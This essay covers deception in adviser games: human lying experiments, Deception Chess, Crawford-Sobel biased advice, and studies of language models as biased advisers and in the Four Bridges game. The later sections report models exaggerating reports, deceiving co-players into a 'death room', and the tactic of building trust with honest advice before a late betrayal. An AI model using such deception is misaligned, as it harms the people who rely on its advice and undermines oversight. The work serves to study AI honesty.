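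Because the programs never lie, a single lie reveals that the adviser is human. From then on, the advisee can do no better than to pick 0.5. A human adviser therefore mainly has to decide when to tell the first lie.

### Waiting for the round that counts

In equilibrium, hostile advisers first lie at different points in the first five rounds, and only about 14% wait until the fifth. The number who wait can't exceed the number of truthful programs. If it did, an advisee who had heard four true messages would think the fifth was probably false, so a hostile adviser would do better by telling the truth.

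In the experiment, 28% of the human advisers told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round. Almost none told the truth in all five. Out of every 100 advisers, about 22 were people who waited until the fifth round to lie, and 20 were friendly programs that always told the truth. After four true messages, the probability that the adviser was friendly was only about 47%, so the fifth message was slightly more likely to be false than true. Yet advisees who had heard no lies picked a number about 0.29 away from that message on average, as if they thought it 71% likely to be true.

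Over the first five rounds, advisers who waited earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. In an equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same.

Ettinger and Jehiel looked at 212 cases in which the advisee reached the fifth round without having heard a lie. In 57% of them, the advisee trusted the adviser more with every round, including the fifth. In 24%, the advisee grew more trusting for four rounds and then became cautious in the fifth, when the stakes rose. The cautious advisees could expect 695 points over the five rounds. The trusting ones could expect 615, less than the 675 an advisee would have earned by ignoring every message and always picking 0.5.

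### The wrong estimate of a hostile adviser

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these mistakes by supposing that most players reason coarsely. A coarse advisee has heard that human advisers lie half the time and assumes that each message from a human has a 50% chance of being a lie, regardless of earlier messages. If so, only one human adviser in 16 would tell the truth four times in a row. Among 80 people and 20 programs, 5 people and all 20 programs would do so. After four true messages, the coarse advisee is therefore 80% sure of facing a program and sees only a 10% chance that the fifth message is false.

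This advisee applies Bayes' rule correctly but underestimates *h*, the probability that a hostile adviser would behave as observed. The advisee puts *h* at about 6%, but more than a quarter of hostile advisers told the truth four times in order to lie in the fifth round.

Against such an advisee, waiting is the best tactic. A hostile adviser who waits earns 36 points over the first four rounds and 405 in the fifth, for a total of 441. One who lies in the first round earns 236 points over the same five rounds.

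Ettinger and Jehiel suppose that three quarters of players on both sides are coarse and one quarter are sophisticated. Sophisticated hostile advisers always wait until the fifth round to lie. Coarse ones lie at random, and their first lie falls in the fifth round one time in 32. About 27% of hostile advisers should therefore wait, very close to the 28% in the data. But Ettinger and Jehiel chose the one-quarter figure because it fits, so the variants of the game are a better test.

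| Version of the game | Equilibrium prediction | Coarse-reasoning prediction | Advisers who waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Half as many truthful programs | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Fifth round counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 14% | 27% | 5% |

The coarse account predicts behavior much better than the equilibrium account when there are fewer truthful programs. When the fifth round counts for more, the equilibrium prediction is closer to the observed figure, but it is a rise from the main version, and the observed figure fell. Neither account explains why so few advisers waited when the game ended after the fifth round. The evidence that people trust too much at the critical moment is therefore stronger than the evidence that the coarse account explains why.

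The setting may also have encouraged coarse reasoning, because the instructions gave advisees an average rate of lying but no information about its timing. Behaviour was roughly the same in an early variant where advisers could lie as often as they liked.

Advisees learned from experience. In sessions where they knew the human advisers' aims, waiting worked well for advisers in the first two games, but in the next three it no longer worked significantly better than other tactics. In the last two games of those sessions, 60% of the advisees who had already met an adviser who waited became cautious in the fifth round, compared with 17% of those who had not. The sample was small, and learning this way helps little if the first betrayal is catastrophic.

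### Deception chess

Ettinger and Jehiel's advisees couldn't check a message before acting on it, but chess players can partly judge the advice they get. Miller and colleagues suggested a variant of their proposal in which the advisee gets friendly and hostile advice on the same move, most of it hostile, without knowing which is which. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports a game of this kind between a weak human player and a computer program.

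The player had three advisers. Zane, who organised the game, was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose. Zane very roughly estimated the United States Chess Federation ratings as 800 to 900 for the player, 1,200 to 1,300 for the program he played against and 1,500 to 1,600 for the advisers. By the standard rating formula, the player alone would score about 9% against the program, and one of the advisers would score about 85%. The four discussed the moves in a group chat for two and a half hours, and the player won.

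He nevertheless failed to identify the honest adviser. Afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being honest, compared with one third for a random guess. This liar had planned to build trust with almost entirely honest advice and betray the player later, but the program played badly and lost before the liar had a good opportunity to do so. The liar thought that another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough to sabotage the game.

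A single piece of advice may reveal little about the adviser's motives. At move 21 of one chess game, the honest adviser recommended an active queen move. The liar also thought it was the best move, but invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. The player believed the liar and made a quieter move. A chess engine later showed that the worry was justified, so the liar had saved the player from a possible disaster and gained trust by doing so.

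The player also rejected honest advice because it looked suspicious. Near the end, Zane recommended a sacrifice that led to a simpler endgame that seemed winning, and the player declined. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid suggesting moves that look like traps. Miller and colleagues had foreseen this problem for friendly oracles.

#### Judging moves instead of advisers

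The player won because he focused on whether each move was good rather than which adviser was honest. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. He also took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, which was sensible because one of them was certainly honest. He avoided recommended positions that looked risky.

Players can judge advisers by their moves only to the extent that they can see what is wrong with a bad move. Zane wanted a larger gap in skill between the player and the advisers, and doubted that the result would carry over to AI systems far more capable than the people they advise. The liars also seem not to have known each other's roles, since one was only 90% sure by the end which adviser was honest. Liars who could coordinate would not have corrected each other's bad suggestions.

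Zane organised one more game, with a player who was new to chess and advisers rated about 1,900 on Chess.com. The program was weaker than in the first game, but this time the player lost. The decisive moment came when a liar told him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was running short and the player took the rook at once. His opponent then captured his queen and later checkmated him.

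Afterwards, this player was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was a liar. He had not understood that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly picked out the second. He judged the advisers better than the winner of the first game did, though he was worse at judging moves. He couldn't follow a line of play more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers could discuss only general ideas with him, which gave the honest adviser less chance to prove a point.

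Two games are too few to show how much the skill gap mattered. The second player also misread chess notation several times and was short of time, so he or she might have lost even with three honest advisers. Zane played no comparison games without advisers or with only honest ones.

### An adviser whose bias is known

It is hard to calculate how much a rational chess player should learn from suspicious advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a simpler situation in which the advisee knows exactly what the adviser wants. In the standard example, the state *ω* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The advisee chooses an action *a* and loses (*a* − *ω*)². The adviser loses (*a* − *ω* − *b*)², so the adviser's ideal action is always higher than the advisee's by a known amount *b*.

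Suppose *ω* is the right defence budget, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a general always wants 0.1 more than the minister does. If the minister believed every figure, the general would report 0.5 when the right budget was 0.4, so exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel prove that the adviser in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains *ω*.

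The lengths of the intervals follow from the general's incentives at each boundary. Suppose the boundary *t* has an interval of length *ℓ* below it and one of length *m* above it. The minister picks the midpoint of whichever interval the general names, which is *t* − *ℓ*/2 for the lower one and *t* + *m*/2 for the upper one. If the right budget is exactly *t*, the general must be indifferent between the two messages, so the general's ideal budget, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the midpoints. This gives *m* = *ℓ* + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

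With *N* intervals, of which the first has length *ℓ*₁, the lengths must add up to 1:

*Nℓ*₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *ℓ*₁ must be positive, *N* distinguishable messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For a bias of 0.1, that expression is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the general can send only two. The first interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2, or 0.3. The general says "low" if the right budget is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The minister then chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the right budget is exactly 0.3, the general wants 0.4, which is halfway between the minister's two choices.

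"Low" is the more precise message because a general who wants more money has less reason to say it falsely. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the general can't credibly send even two different messages, so the advice is worthless.

The general's vague advice reduces the minister's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. But the vagueness also hurts the general, whose average loss is 0.041. If the minister knew the exact state, she would choose the right budget and the general would lose only 0.01. The general can't get that result by promising to be exact, because the minister knows that the general would exaggerate if she believed the promise.

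### Language models as biased advisers

According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, laboratory experiments have confirmed that advisers reveal less as their interests diverge from the advisee's, but have found little or no support for the predicted intervals. Human advisers tend instead to add some amount to the true number, so advisees can learn more than the theory predicts.

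In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave the adviser's role to language models. They first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, then four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each prompt stated the true number, the bias and the model's own aim, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed that honest communication is important. The researchers used the same 200 random states for each combination of model, bias and prompt, and collected 39,569 messages, including those from follow-up tests.

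They measured what share of the information about the state each message conveyed, from 0% for an uninformative message to 100% for an exact one. They left Llama out of the averages because it broke the required format too often.

| Adviser's bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information conveyed in that equilibrium | Information conveyed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
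| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The language models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the theory allows. They revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they disclosed almost everything when the bias was smallest.

However, the models typically exaggerated by reporting the true number plus their own bias, much as people do. With a bias of 0.12 and a true number of 0.40, a typical report would be 0.52. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports across all three prompts were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias, so models exaggerated even when they had just read that honesty was important.

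#### Could the models have played the equilibrium?

In a follow-up test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. This doesn't prove that the reasoning models worked out the intervals, since the formula is standard and was probably in their training data.

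The researchers also gave the models a number of intervals too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so at most 2% of the time. GPT-5.5, which had done well with the correct number, mostly followed the wrong one.

The first analysis missed most of this ability because the software that converted messages into numbers read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and mixed it with reports such as 0.51. It classed GPT-5.5 as using two intervals when most of its messages described the correct seven. The researchers found the mistake by checking the wording of the messages.

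The models would not have gained by playing the equilibrium, because the receiver in this study was a statistical procedure that had learned how each model's messages related to the true state and could subtract the exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, a model that revealed the state lost about 0.014 on average, whereas it would have lost about 0.050 with the equilibrium strategy. Being told the number of intervals made the models' results worse in 29 of 32 cases.

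Older models have also played the advisee. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recreated an experiment in which a manufacturer tells a supplier how much demand to expect and the supplier decides how much capacity to build. Standard theory predicts that the forecasts are uninformative and the supplier ignores them. In simulations with six models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-70B, manufacturers raised their forecasts by 0.39 to 0.99 units for each extra unit of expected demand, and suppliers raised capacity by 0.20 to 0.63 units for each extra unit of forecast. People in the original experiment also showed some honesty and trust, contrary to the theory.

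### A game in which silence can pay

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, the models had to send a message to a receiver who knew their habits. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested models that could stay silent and whose listeners didn't know that anyone had information to share.

Four models choose between four rooms, three with food and one "death room". A player alone in a food room gets 2 points, two who share get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. A player in the death room loses 1. Only one player knows which room is the death room, and in the main version the others don't know that anybody does. If all four avoid the death room, at least two have to share a food room. If one of the others enters it, the remaining three can each have a food room to themselves. The informed player can therefore gain from another's mistake, but it can also warn everyone and still get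 2 points if the group agrees to leave it a food room of its own.

Eight models each played the informed role 49 times. Casey and colleagues classed their behaviour as deceptive in 73% of games. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another player. Grok more often stayed silent or supported a plan that put somebody else there. If silence didn't count as deception, Grok's rate would be much lower, but the two Claude models' rates wouldn't change much.

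Claude Sonnet 5 took part in both studies. As a biased adviser in the first, it revealed almost everything, but in Four Bridges it behaved deceptively in 59% of its games. An advisee who had seen only the first study would have expected much less deception.

Telling all the players that one of them knew the location of the death room almost eliminated deception in six of the eight models, whereas telling the informed player that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. This is probably because staying silent is harder once the others can ask who knows. The advisee's awareness that someone is better informed, which is an assumption of oracle games, may therefore do much to keep advisers honest.

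Suspicion was also linked to mistakes. When the informed player gave an honest warning, the others often challenged it, and those who did entered the death room twice as often as those who didn't. The challenges may not have caused the mistakes, since the players who challenged warnings may have differed in other ways.

Developers can also change how honest a model is. In further games with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, Casey and colleagues eliminated deception by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. A form of honesty training reduced deception to 6%.

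### Relying on honesty outside equilibrium

An adviser who reports the state plus a fixed bias is useful, but the arrangement is unstable. Suppose the general always adds 0.12 and the minister subtracts it. A general who noticed this could add 0.24 and get the larger budget. If the minister then subtracted 0.24, the general could add 0.36.

With a small, known bias, this instability does limited harm. Suppose the minister always subtracts 0.12. A general who exploits this will aim for a budget 0.12 above the right one but no higher, because a higher budget would be worse for the general too. The minister therefore does better relying on a habit that may not last, with a squared error of at most 0.0144, than in the most informative equilibrium, where the general has no reason to falsify messages but her squared error averages 0.0352.

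That protection disappears if the adviser may be hostile, because a hostile adviser has no reason to stop at 0.12. The advisee then needs evidence about the adviser's motives as well as its habits. The reports in *Truthful AI Advisors* provide very little evidence about motives. A selfish model that expected the receiver to take its number literally would also have reported the state plus its bias, to get exactly the action it wanted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when being vague would benefit them.

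Honest behaviour in Four Bridges is better evidence, because a player could gain by deceiving the others. GPT-5.6 Terra's record there should raise an advisee's trust in it more than any number of accurate reports in a game where accuracy was also the selfish choice. But a player could gain at most a few points in a game, and an adviser waiting for a bigger opportunity would also behave honestly there.

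An advisee also can't safely assume that a hostile adviser will follow the equilibrium. In the fifth round of Ettinger and Jehiel's game, an advisee who trusted the equilibrium calculation would have put the probability of a friendly adviser at about 64%, when the true figure was 47%. By picking 0.5 in that round, the advisee could have secured 375 of the 500 points at stake without estimating how many advisers were waiting to lie.
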